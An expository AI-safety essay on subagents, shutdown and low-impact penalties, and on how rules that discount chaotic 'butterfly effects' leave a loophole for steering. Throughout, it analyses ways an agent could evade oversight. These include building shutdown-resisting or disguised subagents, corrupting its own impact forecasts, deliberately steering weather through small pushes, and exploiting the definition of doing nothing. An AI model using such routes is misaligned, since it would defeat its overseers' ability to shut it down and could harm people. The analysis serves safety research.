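# Deliberate steering through chaotic systems, and safety rules that discount butterfly effects

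## Why a definition of an AI's influence has to deal with chaos

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some plans for keeping such systems safe require a definition of how far an agent's influence reaches, so that people can limit or end it. The broadest definition counts everything that would have gone differently without the agent. But weather, markets and human lives magnify tiny differences, so after some years this definition covers almost everything that happens. Researchers have therefore proposed rules that leave out chaotic or unforeseeable effects, which raises the question of whether an agent could achieve its goal through those effects.

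Shutdown is the clearest case where a definition is needed. When an operator tells an AI to shut down, someone has to decide which other systems must stop with it. The AI may have started copies of itself on rented servers, trained a smaller model to do part of its work and hired contractors, and ending the original process doesn't stop any of them. Such a helper is usually called a *subagent*, meaning a system that pursues goals and that another agent caused to exist or to act as it does. A *successor* is a subagent that keeps acting after someone has changed, replaced or shut down the original agent.

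### The subagent problem

In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that switching off an AI achieves little once it has created subagents to carry out its task. Engineers can install an off button, and Armstrong thinks they can also motivate the AI to let people press it. But even an AI with a motive to shut itself down has no reason to give its subagents the same motive. An AI can get around other limits in the same way. If it may use only so many computer cycles, it can use some of them to build a subagent without the limit. An "oracle", a system confined to answering questions, can stay confined while it arranges for an unconfined copy of itself. In Armstrong's view, creating subagents with the same motivation is a good move for an AI with almost any goal.

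A ban on subagents would need a definition of them, and Armstrong thinks a definition is almost impossible to give. It is unclear whether a person whom the AI pays counts as its subagent, and whether that person has to stop work when the AI does. A thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate might be one subagent, a thousand, or just some software. Armstrong's best attempt is to define subagents as reactive intelligences with planning abilities, which one would recognise by their effect on natural events. A meteor on course for Earth ought to have an enormous effect on the future, so if it ends up having hardly any, something has reacted and planned.

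An AI under this definition would program its subagents not to be "reactive" in the defined sense. Any other imperfect definition would have the same problem, because a capable agent has every reason to study the rule that binds it, and each flaw in the rule allows it to build some kind of subagent freely. Subagents could also be disguised, so an inspector would have trouble specifying what to look for. In a companion piece, *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong points out that agents need not have recognisable sensors, actuators and goals, and that someone could hide one in internet traffic or in the natural movements of the solar system.

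### How recent shutdown proposals treat subagents

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigibility* in 2015 for the property of an AI that lets people correct it or turn it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases one of their original requirements as saying that any subagents or successors the agent constructs must themselves respect shutdown commands. Later writers often narrow the problem by leaving this requirement out. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a sceptical review of the arguments that shutdown will be hard, considers only how an agent responds to shutdown requests, not whether people keep the ability to shut a system down as it evolves.

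Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, also sets aside the wider idea of corrigibility, but does discuss new agents that an agent might build. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is roughly the life of an agent up to its shutdown. A POST agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but has no preference between a shorter life and a longer one. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent is neutral about shutdown: it never gives up anything it values to shift probability between an early shutdown and a late one. Perfect copies of the agent are easy to make and would be neutral too. To build a version with the same abilities but without the neutrality, the agent would probably have to train it, and would then face an alignment problem of its own. Thornley adds that people can watch for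 this more easily than for every possible kind of resistance.

One of Thornley's own examples shows how an agent that is neutral about when it is shut down can still have reason to build a subagent that resists shutdown. A money-making agent awaits a coin toss. One result means it will earn nothing more before shutdown, and the other means it could earn $3 more, though people will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the profitable result comes up. The robot cuts the overall chance of early shutdown from 40% to 10%, and the agent is indifferent to that change. But the average total when shutdown comes late rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, because more of those cases now include the extra $3, while the total when shutdown comes early is $2 either way. So the neutral agent builds the robot. Thornley replies that the agent must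 be able to bind the robot in advance, and that if doing so uses up enough resources, the agent no longer has an incentive to build it.

A follow-up paper of April 2026, *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, reports training language models toward this neutrality. The average probability that Qwen3-8B would give something up to influence its own shutdown time fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it fell from 0.42 to 0.23. In reply to a reader, one author concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create subagents. The agent would create them if doing so looked good enough for each possible length of its life. The author expects people to notice such attempts, since the agent would give up nothing to keep them covert. That offers some reassurance where hiding a subagent would require a sacrifice, but none where the subagent would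 be hard to spot anyway.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) includes subagents in its mathematics. The transformation takes a goal and constructs a version of it that gives the agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or changes to its goal. The new version rewards the agent for what it would achieve if it could reject such changes without penalty, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. To make this property carry over to new agents, Hudson assumes a known set of actions that create agents without it, and gives every action in the set a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain. Hudson notes in a footnote that the set has to be more complete the more performance the agent gives up by forgoing the forbidden subagents, because the agent will accept a loss of up to that amount to stay technically outside the set. Hudson also grants that in practice someone must define when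 an agent has created another and by which action, and names the boundaries of agents as a subject for further research. The paper's two experiments, in small simulated grids, test shutdown and goal updates but don't involve subagents.

In Nayebi's model, an agent creates a subagent through an explicit action, "spawn", which starts a new process with a given policy. The state of the world includes a register of all active subagents. Each subagent inherits the original agent's values in strict order of priority: deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task itself. Within the model, this bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent altered by an adversary will ever violate corrigibility, since such an algorithm would also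 solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program ever stops). Checks over a limited number of steps remain feasible.

Hudson and Nayebi thus prove their results for worlds in which the creation of an agent is a labelled event. Somebody can probably attach the label when the subagent is a robot or a newly launched program. It is much less clear how to label the employee or the scattered code, and an agent with an incentive to avoid the label will look for cases like these.

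### The counterfactual footprint

One can do without the label by comparing two worlds. Call the whole rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions its *policy*. Call the alternative with which one compares its behaviour the *baseline*, for instance that nobody ever switched the agent on. Write W(π) for the history of the world if the agent follows its policy π, and W(β) for the history under the baseline β. The agent's *counterfactual footprint* is everything in which the two histories differ. For shutdown, the part that matters is the part that pursues goals. A process g counts as the agent's if:

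- g pursues goals in W(π), and
- in W(β), g either does not exist or behaves differently.

When the order to shut down comes, it applies to every such process.

This definition removes the need to list forbidden forms of delegation. The copy on the rented server, the smaller model and the contractor's project all belong to the footprint because they would not exist if the AI had never run. Disguising a subagent gains the agent much less than before, because the footprint depends on whether the subagent would have existed anyway, not on what it looks like. People still have to recognise goal-directed processes, which is hard, but they don't have to reconstruct how the agent brought them about.

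Related ideas are common in AI safety. *Low impact*, an entry on the AI alignment site Arbital, describes a hypothetical agent that fills a cauldron while affecting as little else as possible, unlike the self-replicating brooms of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Armstrong sees the same advantage for subagents, because methods that limit an AI's influence also limit what it can achieve through subagents, without preventing it from creating them or requiring it to destroy them. But Armstrong worries that the subagents would still be around if the definition of influence had loopholes.

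*Detecting agents and subagents* considers searching for a powerful agent by finding which part of the present would be most valuable to know in order to predict the future. The agent could disrupt this search by computing a cryptographic hash, a scrambled digest, of the positions of all the atoms in the solar system and basing its behaviour on the result. Every atom would then be very important. Armstrong's answer is to compare with a world without the agent, where the atoms' positions have no such importance. This works if importance means usefulness for prediction, because knowing the position of one stray atom in that world doesn't help anyone predict anything, but if importance means making a difference to what happens later, the atoms matter even without the agent.

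### How chaos magnifies small differences

In a *chaotic system*, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they change the outcome. If two copies start a small distance d₀ apart, the distance between them after time t is at first roughly d₀·e^(λt), where λ is a positive growth rate. The growth levels off once the copies are about as far apart as two states picked at random.

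*The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* (Campbell, 2025) recounts how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across the classic case by accident in 1961. He reran a weather model with a dozen variables after rounding one value from .506127 to .506, and the forecast changed dramatically. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference of 0.000127 doubles at regular intervals. After 12 doublings it reaches 0.52, which is more than the original value. Rounding a thousand times more finely would delay this by only about ten doublings. In 1972 Lorenz asked in a lecture whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, and *butterfly effect* has since come to mean a large difference in outcome caused by a tiny difference in an earlier event.

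In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, the philosopher Brett Park argues that the tornado in Lorenz's question can depend on the butterfly's flap even though flapping does not make tornadoes more likely. If the butterfly flaps and a tornado follows, there would probably have been no tornado in an otherwise identical world without the flap, so the tornado depends on it. To explain why the probability stays the same, Park represents all the slightly different ways the butterfly might have flapped as one cookie, and all the ways it might have kept still as another. Sprinkles mark the starting states that lead to a tornado. They are tiny, numerous and scattered at random, and they cover the same share of both cookies. A change from one exact state to another can therefore easily determine whether a tornado forms, even though a tornado is equally likely whether the butterfly flaps or keeps still.

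The mathematical property behind this is mixing, after the way in which a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water. For any two broadly described events A and B, the probability of B at time t, given A at time 0, approaches the plain probability of B as t grows:

P(B at t | A at 0) → P(B).

Park writes that if you change almost any event in the distant past, "you effectively re-roll the dice" for all present ones. Whether a butterfly's flap then *causes* a tornado depends on which philosophical theory of causation one adopts. Park concludes that the ordinary concept of a cause does not determine the answer, and expects most cases in chaotic systems over long periods to be like this. A definition of an AI's influence therefore has to specify when the AI counts as having brought about a later system, because the everyday meaning of "cause" will not settle it.

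### How the footprint comes to include almost everything

An AI can take the place of the butterfly. Nobody switched it on in the baseline world, but in the actual world its servers give off heat, its purchases move a few prices, and its answers keep some people at their desks a minute longer. Campbell puts the practical limit of weather forecasting at a couple of weeks, and some time after that the two worlds will have different storms. Different storms cause different delays and cancellations, so different people meet. Even couples who meet in both worlds have different children, because which sperm cell reaches the egg depends on the exact moment. After a few generations hardly anyone alive in one world exists in the other, so different people run the firms, governments and laboratories and build the AI systems. Nearly every goal-directed process on Earth is then either missing from the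 baseline world or behaves differently there, which is enough to include it in the AI's footprint.

Processes that already exist join the AI's footprint faster, because they only have to behave differently. An otherwise unrelated trading program joins as soon as it reacts to a price that the AI has nudged.

Meteorologists disagree about whether a real butterfly could set off a distant tornado, as Lorenz's question suggests. Roger Pielke Sr. tells Campbell that a flap cannot lead to a tornado thousands of kilometres away under any circumstances, and Bo-Wen Shen insists that the effect is a metaphor. Park also sets aside some complications of real weather, including that small errors vary greatly in how far they grow. A wingbeat may die out, but an AI's footprint does not depend on butterflies. An AI at work disturbs the world on a human scale from its first day, and a conversation that runs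 a minute long can change who is conceived that night without acting through the weather. The meteorologists' dispute therefore bears on how quickly the footprint grows, but hardly on whether it grows.

Counting only differences in the broad outcome helps less with shutdown than one would hope. Much would turn out the same without a particular person. If Einstein had never lived, another physicist would presumably have found relativity before long, though nobody but Dostoevsky would have written *The Brothers Karamazov*. But the other physicist would still be a different person pursuing different goals, and the footprint has to sort goal-directed processes. Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* warns that an AI might be able to hack coarse measurements, and that they may group together worlds which people would find very different.

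When the footprint is this large, the definition is no longer useful for safety rules. An order to shut down everything in the footprint would, after a few decades, apply to nearly every organisation on the planet. A limit on the footprint's size wouldn't work either, because an AI that fills one cauldron and stops would exceed it, as would an AI that secretly builds a successor. Choosing another baseline doesn't help much, because almost any two policies differ in some physical detail, and over enough time that difference is enough to produce a footprint this large.

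The natural fix is a *butterfly-effect filter*, a rule that removes chaotic or unforeseeable effects from the footprint. Park's analysis suggests which effects to remove. The contractor is far more likely to be working on the AI's project in a world with the AI than in one without it, while a particular stranger is about equally unlikely to found a shipping company eighty years from now in either world. *The mathematics of reduced impact* accordingly estimates the probability of each possible world under each alternative, and only then takes the difference. Estimating the difference directly runs into trouble with chaos, because the alternative under study may well set off a hurricane somewhere. Versions of the filter differ mainly in whose forecasts count, but all of them would keep the effect on the contractor in the footprint and remove the shipping company.

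According to Park, the equal odds hold as long as the probabilities of the various starting states are not tailored to a particular outcome. There is no reason to expect such tailoring with a butterfly. But an agent that could work out where different small disturbances lead, and chose between them on that basis, would break the condition.

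## Rules that discount unforeseeable effects

Most proposed rules for discounting butterfly effects come from research on low-impact AI, where designers subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for every departure from the baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why the simple version of this penalty fails in a chaotic system. If the penalty is large, the agent does nothing, since almost any action would lose it too much reward. If the designers lower the penalty until the agent acts, the agent may do real harm, because the penalty does not separate harm from a chaotic change such as different weather. According to the Arbital entry, a penalty that is at its maximum for every action has no effect on which action the agent chooses.

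Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose several penalties meant to avoid this. Each fits into one formula for what the agent maximises:

U = u − μR

The term u is the agent's score on its task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets the penalty's weight. Armstrong and Levinstein give u an upper bound that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty but leave R unbounded, so no success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact.

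Their baseline is a world in which the AI never starts. To give that world a real probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal getting through, and ¬X ("not X") for the gas blocking it. One can then ask how probable an outcome is given X and given ¬X.

R has to leave out two kinds of difference. Coarse-graining leaves out differences that don't matter to anyone, such as those in the positions of particles. Forecasts made in advance leave out chaotic effects that do matter, such as a change in who wins an election.

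### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining means sorting all possible worlds into groups, or cells, and treating the worlds within a cell as the same. Armstrong and Levinstein sort them by a long list of large-scale variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. V_w is the list of values that these variables take in a world w, and two worlds share a cell if their lists match. The penalty is

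R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

P(V_w | X) is the probability that the world ends up in w's cell if the AI starts, and P(V_w | ¬X) is the probability if it doesn't. The vertical bars give the absolute difference between the two, and max_w takes the largest difference across all cells. The AI estimates these probabilities, so nobody has to measure the variables. Comparing fully specified worlds instead of cells would fail, because each such world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so one of its two probabilities would always be zero.

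Coarse-graining discounts any difference that leaves every variable on the list unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, in the hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. They leave out variables too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption, but would include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the rule also covers subagents, because it depends only on the state of the world. Penalties on the agent's own abilities can miss subagents, since a subagent can have abilities that the agent lacks.

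The physical size of an effect is a poor guide to which variables belong on the list. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example, in which an AI's actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and the AI calculates that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if effects were measured by displaced mass. Somebody therefore has to choose variables that people care about, or at least variables that would change if something people care about changed.

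However, Lindner and colleagues note that describing the environment with broad variables doesn't make it less sensitive to small disturbances, and that the results can show up in those variables too. A hurricane, for example, changes the air pressure over a whole region. Whether the penalty discounts the hurricane depends on how the penalty uses probabilities.

### Comparing forecasts made in advance

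In his 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong imagines a "master" AI whose only action is to write the source code of a "disciple" AI. The code passes along a wire, where a random event may erase it. For each program it considers, the master makes one forecast of the future in which the disciple exists and another in which it doesn't. It then compares these forecasts, instead of forecasting how different the two worlds will be.

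Suppose a hurricane will strike exactly one of 100 places. The disciple's activity disturbs the air, so the hurricane will probably strike a different place than it otherwise would, but nobody can tell which. Each place has a 1% chance of being hit whether or not the disciple runs.

- To find the difference between the two forecasts, the master subtracts 1% from 1% for each place and gets zero everywhere. With imperfect estimates the result would be close to zero.
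- To forecast the difference between the two worlds, the master asks how likely the hurricane is to strike different places in them. If chaos has erased any connection between the two landing places, they coincide with probability 100 × (1/100 × 1/100) = 1/100. So the worlds differ with probability 0.99, out of a possible maximum of 1.

The forecast difference is always at least as large as the difference between forecasts. If the disciple raises the chance that the hurricane hits a certain town from 1% to 20%, the hurricane's landing place must differ between the two worlds at least 19% of the time. The forecast difference can also be larger than the difference between forecasts, as the example shows. The two measures agree if the master can predict the hurricane perfectly. The master then knows that the town will be hit in one world and spared in the other, so both measures are 1.

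Published formulas don't always reflect the distinction. Arbital gives a penalty proportional to the expected distance between the outcomes of two policies. This is a forecast difference, and it would be large for the hurricane. Naiff and Goel argue that only predictable impact should count, but their coarse-grained penalty is the expected distance between the two worlds' lists of variables. A storm with an unknown destination would therefore raise it almost as much as one the AI had aimed.

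The choice of measure also affects the agent's incentives. An early objection in the thread under *The mathematics of reduced impact* is that a coarse-grained penalty would lead the AI to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would otherwise have taken. In one commenter's example, an oracle's answer makes someone sneeze, the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, and the oracle breaks out to destroy Florida itself. This is a real danger if the penalty is the expected distance between worlds. But if the penalty compares forecasts, and the sneeze hasn't changed the odds of a hurricane, the oracle has no effect to cancel.

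Another commenter explains why the odds should stay the same. The commenter treats the hurricane as the result of a million yes-or-no events and supposes that it occurs if an odd number of them happen. Changing any one event then always changes whether there is a hurricane. But if even one of the other events is a fair coin toss, the probability of a hurricane is 50% either way. Many much smaller doubts have nearly the same effect. If a forecaster were 99% sure about each of 1,000 other events, independently, learning about the sneeze would change the probability of a hurricane by only 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion.

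A small act can still have large, foreseeable effects. The same thread describes an oracle that must say whether a certain program halts. The answer would prove a theorem, the theorem would make a new energy technology possible, and the oracle can work all this out beforehand. A comparison of forecasts counts this effect in full, although the answer is only one word.

The literature on harm contains the same split. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm case by case, as the expected loss compared with what would have happened under a default action, without subtracting the cases that turned out better. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) contrasts this with "interventionist harm", Sarvet and Stensrud's term for harm at the level of a population. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The population comparison finds no harm, but the drug may do nothing,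 or it may save half the patients and kill the half who would otherwise have recovered. A trial reveals only the two recovery rates, which put the share of harmed patients somewhere between 0 and 50%. Those rates are enough to compare forecasts, but forecasting the difference between two worlds also requires knowing how each patient's outcomes with and without the drug are related, which no trial can show.

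### The breakfast and the election

Armstrong and Levinstein use a story to argue that an AI's impact should be judged in advance. On the day of a very close election, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. In hindsight, the breakfast decided the election. Armstrong and Levinstein still think it shouldn't count as high impact, because many minor effects could have swung an election this close. They propose asking what changes one could have predicted from knowing that the AI was on. If the voter is as unpredictable as they suppose, Alice's chances were about the same with either breakfast, so the impact penalty is close to zero.

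The story combines two reasons for leniency: nobody could foresee the effect, and almost anything could have caused it. Only the second reason applies if the AI knows the voter well enough to be sure that apricots mean a vote for Alice. Something trivial could still have swung the election, but the forecast now depends on the breakfast, so the penalty counts the breakfast's effect. Large numbers of close calls also seem unlikely to be harmless. An agent allowed to settle a great many of them could push important features of the world a long way in one direction, even if something trivial could have settled each one.

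Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing forecasts for a related reason. A chaotic environment is sensitive to every disturbance, and most disturbances don't come from the agent. They would compare the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline's actions, averaging both over the possible disturbances from other sources. In 2021 they knew of no method that had implemented this.

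The low-impact part of Nayebi's 2025 framework, which comes fourth in the agent's order of priorities, is close to this idea. It takes a set of auxiliary goals u₁ to u_k, each with a value between 0 and 1, and computes

(1/k) · Σ |E_b[u_i] − E_b′[u_i]|,

where E_b is the agent's expectation under its current beliefs and E_b′ is its expectation once it has acted and seen the human's response. The current beliefs serve as the baseline because Nayebi's imaginary "do nothing" action leaves the world as it is. Since the formula subtracts one expectation from another, an unforeseeable effect that leaves both the same costs nothing. But expectations can hide changes that the agent does foresee. If an auxiliary goal was certain to have the value 0.5 and the agent turns this into a fair gamble between 0 and 1, the expectation is still 0.5.

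The coarse-grained penalty has a different blind spot. Suppose that without the AI the hurricane would strike one of 50 northern towns, all equally likely, and that the AI is certain to send it to one of 50 southern towns instead, again all equally likely. Each town's probability changes by only 1/50, so the maximum gap is 0.02, even though the AI has certainly moved the hurricane. With billions of variables, there are so many cells that the maximum could be tiny. It becomes large when the AI makes one particular cell likely, for instance by bringing the world under tight control. Summing the gaps over all cells, which Armstrong considered in 2012, avoids the problem. In this example the sum is 2, the highest possible value.

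### Importance for predicting the future

If an AI is about to fill the universe with paperclips, then knowing about the AI is worth more to a forecaster than nearly any other fact. For a low-impact AI, this knowledge should be no more valuable than many other pieces of information. Armstrong and Levinstein express the idea as

R = max |E(u′ | S ∪ X) − E(u′ | S ∪ ¬X)|,

where the maximum runs over every utility function u′ in a large set U and every collection of facts S drawn from a large set F. A utility function assigns a value to each possible future, and E(u′ | S ∪ X) is the value one expects if one knows the facts in S and also knows that the AI is on. The facts in F have to be compatible with the AI being on and with it being off. U should contain more or less everything that humans may care about, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest letting an AI select it. They exclude utility functions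 that care directly about whether the AI is on.

The rule discounts an effect if learning that the AI is on changes none of these expectations by much. For the hurricane, take a utility function that is 1 if a certain town escapes and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is 0.99 with or without the AI, so R is zero for this function. But if F includes enough detail about the atmosphere to predict the hurricane's path, the formula selects those facts, and the gap can rise to 1. A larger F therefore makes the rule stricter, and an unlimited F could bring back the butterfly effects it is meant to remove.

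Armstrong encountered this difficulty in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012). He notes that for a forecaster who tracks every particle, the species of a plant in someone's garden is as important as the identity of the next American president. If the plant had been of a different species, the atoms in the Sun would be in different positions within eight minutes. The president matters more, as most people would expect, only if the forecaster cannot trace chaotic effects and has to work with averages such as temperature and pressure.

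The post also considers penalising an AI for changing the relative importance of facts. With no AI, the name of the next president matters more than whether some intricate combination of lights and sounds can hack the human mind. If a superintelligent AI intends to take over this year, the second fact matters more, because the AI could use such a combination and the election may never take place. To avoid the penalty, an AI would have to take over using only facts that would have mattered about as much without it.

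### Undetectability

A Londoner of the nineteenth century who left no record whatsoever probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein turn this into a test for an AI, which is whether a later observer with all the evidence could tell that the AI had run. They take a slice of the future, say the state of things 50 years on, and write g for the events in it and b for the background information from before the AI started. P is the judgement of an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. The AI can't compute P, so it uses its own expectation E′ of what P would be:

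R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|).

The penalty is zero if the AI expects the ideal reasoner to find the future equally probable either way. But an ideal reasoner with access to everything in the slice might always find some trace of the AI, however little the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore consider giving the reasoner a random sample of the data and ask how large the sample must be before it is expected to be more than ten times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other. An AI that has reorganised the planet would be evident from almost any handful of data, while one that has made a few paperclips would not. (The paper sets R equal to the size of this sample. That quantity grows as the AI becomes harder to detect, so its sign has to change before it can serve as a penalty.)

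The test discounts Alice's victory, because an observer who learns that Alice won a close election learns nothing about whether an AI made breakfast. It would count a harmless but unmistakable trace, such as the AI's name carved into a rock. Random sampling reduces this problem, because a small sample would rarely include the rock.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing only the overall shape of the two forecasts, such as how spread out they are. This would discount too much, because an AI that moves a hurricane from one known town to another leaves the shape unchanged.

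### Why unforeseeable effects count as low impact

In the same paper, Armstrong and Levinstein write that an action "certainly has a low impact" if whatever difference it makes disappears into entropy or into a chaotic and unpredictable process. They claim in a footnote that the AI's own limits make the approach easier. When the AI has difficulty predicting an outcome, perhaps because the outcome is chaotic, the probabilities of that outcome with and without the AI will tend to be close together. They think this helps separate small inadvertent effects from the larger deliberate ones that people want to prevent.

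The footnote's reasoning is plausible. To bring about an outcome on purpose, an agent has to believe that its action makes the outcome more likely, which means that its forecast with the action differs from its forecast without it. But the argument assumes that the forecasts used in the penalty are as good as the ones the agent acts on, and an agent has reason to look for cases where they aren't.

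A comment under the 2012 post proposes that the variables on the list should be so chaotic that the AI can't predict how small disturbances affect them, but should respond predictably to large ones. An AI might foresee what its success will do to the Dow Jones average, for instance if the company behind it is about to go public, but it would have more trouble foreseeing the effect on how much the average fluctuates. An AI that could predict even that would face a large penalty for any action, and so would do nothing.

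### Four settings that every filter must fix

A complete filter specifies whose forecasts count, when they are made, which variables they cover, and whether they compare single actions or whole policies. The filter's *reference predictor* is the person, model or ideal reasoner whose forecasts determine what counts as foreseeable.

| Rule | Reference predictor | Time of the forecast | Variables | What it compares |
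|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-graining | The AI | Before the AI acts | Billions of large-scale variables | AI on or off |
| Importance | The AI, given selected facts | Before the AI acts | Expected value of many utility functions | AI on or off |
| Undetectability | An ideal reasoner, as the AI models it | Looking back, perhaps after 50 years | All later events, or a random sample | AI on or off |
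| Nayebi's penalty | The AI | At every step | A set of auxiliary goals | One step or no change |

If the AI is its own reference predictor, the filter becomes stricter as the AI improves, because it can foresee more effects. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect highly capable agents to become more reluctant to act, but they advise against weakening an agent's predictions, because it needs them to avoid side effects. Being its own predictor also gives the agent a motive to corrupt its forecasts. Naiff and Goel think this motive may be even stronger than the motive to tamper with a reward signal, because an agent that believes its impact is low is free to pursue its goals in the real world.

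An effect that nobody can foresee when the AI starts may become foreseeable later, while the AI can still do something about it. For example, forecasters can't predict a hurricane's path a year ahead, but they can the day before landfall. The designers must also decide which future moments to include when forecasting the AI's effects. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, one commenter worries that an AI could seize the world and later rearrange it to match the baseline, and proposes penalising the largest deviation from the baseline at any moment. Another replies that any useful AI will have changed the world enormously after a hundred million years, so the largest deviation will always be huge unless later moments carry less weight.

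Whether a filter excuses obvious harm can depend on which variables it includes. Arbital raises the objection that counting only foreseeable effects might allow an AI to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt. Suppose the poison will kill 100 people at random in a city of a million. Each resident's probability of dying rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so a filter that evaluates residents one at a time hardly responds. Including the city's death toll makes the filter respond, because the AI can foresee 100 additional deaths.

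The last setting matters most for close calls. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI runs with the world in which it doesn't, while Naiff and Goel restate the measures for single actions. Both choices have drawbacks even without chaos. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acts, the agent has an incentive to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes this incentive, but doing nothing is a poor standard for an agent driving a car.

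In a chaotic system, a filter that compares single actions can miss a large effect made up of many small ones. For example, an agent might raise one side's chance of winning from 50% to 51% in each of 10,000 evenly balanced contests. A filter that ignores gaps below 0.02 would discount every one of these changes, because each gap is only 0.01. But the side's expected number of wins rises from 5,000 to 5,100, while luck typically moves the total by about 50. The chance that this side wins more than 5,050 contests therefore rises from about 16% to about 84%. A filter that compares whole policies and includes the total among its variables would count this change.

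## How steering differs from disturbance

A butterfly and an AI can each change where a hurricane lands by moving a little air. The butterfly only *disturbs* the weather, because nothing about its choice of movement favours one landing place over another. An AI would *steer* the weather if it chose its movement because of where the hurricane would then land. The two pushes may look identical to an onlooker. A butterfly-effect filter is meant to discount disturbance, but it might also discount steering.

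### The loophole, premise by premise

The argument that a filter leaves a loophole has four premises:

- The filter leaves out effects that pass through a chaotic system.
- The agent can choose among several actions that the filter treats alike, though they lead to different outcomes.
- The agent knows something about which action leads to which outcome.
- The agent cares about the outcome and chooses accordingly.

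If all of these hold, the agent can make an outcome it wants more likely without adding anything to its penalty.

A butterfly can flap in many slightly different ways that lead to different weather, and a filter would leave out its effect. But the butterfly can't steer the weather, because it doesn't know which flap leads to which storm. It doesn't care either, but even if it wanted a tornado in Texas, it could do no better than flap at random. A farmer who badly wants rain is in much the same position. Conversely, a weather model that can calculate where each small push would lead still doesn't steer if the machine running it never uses the results to choose its own actions.

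The agent does not need complete knowledge, because anything better than a blind guess gives it some influence over the outcome. It also does not have to value the outcome for its own sake. An AI that does not value hurricanes in themselves may still want one if it would help with the task.

The filter can leave the hurricane out as unforeseeable even though the agent foresees it. This can happen if the filter's reference predictor has less information than the agent, or if the designers have exempted the weather as a whole.

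### Chaotic permissiveness

Arbital calls an early form of the loophole "chaotic permissiveness". Suppose someone asks an AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, where impact means the expected distance between the resulting world and one in which the AI does nothing. Any action the AI takes will leave air molecules in different places than if it did nothing, so it might as well steer them where it wants, for instance by causing a hurricane in a chosen area or destroying a target with lightning.

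Every action already receives the maximum penalty, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to avoid any particular action. A filter avoids this by not penalizing chaotic effects, but the AI may then receive no larger penalty for a hurricane it aims deliberately than for one it causes by accident.

Tests on a weaker AI might not reveal the problem. Arbital points out that an AI below human level might model the world as having few causal links, so its actions would seem to leave most things untouched and the penalty would appear to work. Later the AI might realise that everything it does affects the whole atmosphere, and the penalty would no longer distinguish between its actions. Arbital warns that the AI could by then be too intelligent to shut down. It would probably also be better at predicting the weather, so it could gain the ability to steer just as the penalty stopped discouraging steering.

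An AI might also respond to a penalty on chaotic effects by suppressing the chaos. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI that has to paint cars uses nanomachines that also quietly build a weather-control system. The first task still disturbs the weather, but later tasks no longer do. A filter removes this particular motive, because an AI that isn't penalized for disturbing the weather has no penalty to avoid by controlling it.

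Arbital adds that if the penalty rules out the AI's favourite plan, its next choice may be a similar one that the penalty doesn't count as an impact. An AI that can't openly send a hurricane toward a city might try to get the same result with a few well-chosen puffs of air.

### What counts as doing nothing

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection in 2012, in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Another commenter had suggested keeping an AI in an insulated box, penalising it only for effects outside the box over the next hour, and sterilising the box before anyone looked inside. Yudkowsky replied that the butterfly effect would spread from a sterilised box too, because even transistors firing differently have effects that grow over time.

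Yudkowsky's objection concerns the "null action", a baseline in which the AI does nothing. Designers can't specify the motion of every electron, so in practice the null action is a class of behaviours that differ in details such as the radiation from the AI's circuits and the exact timing of its display. Yudkowsky expects the AI to stay inside this class to avoid a huge penalty, and to choose among the behaviours in it to serve its other goals.

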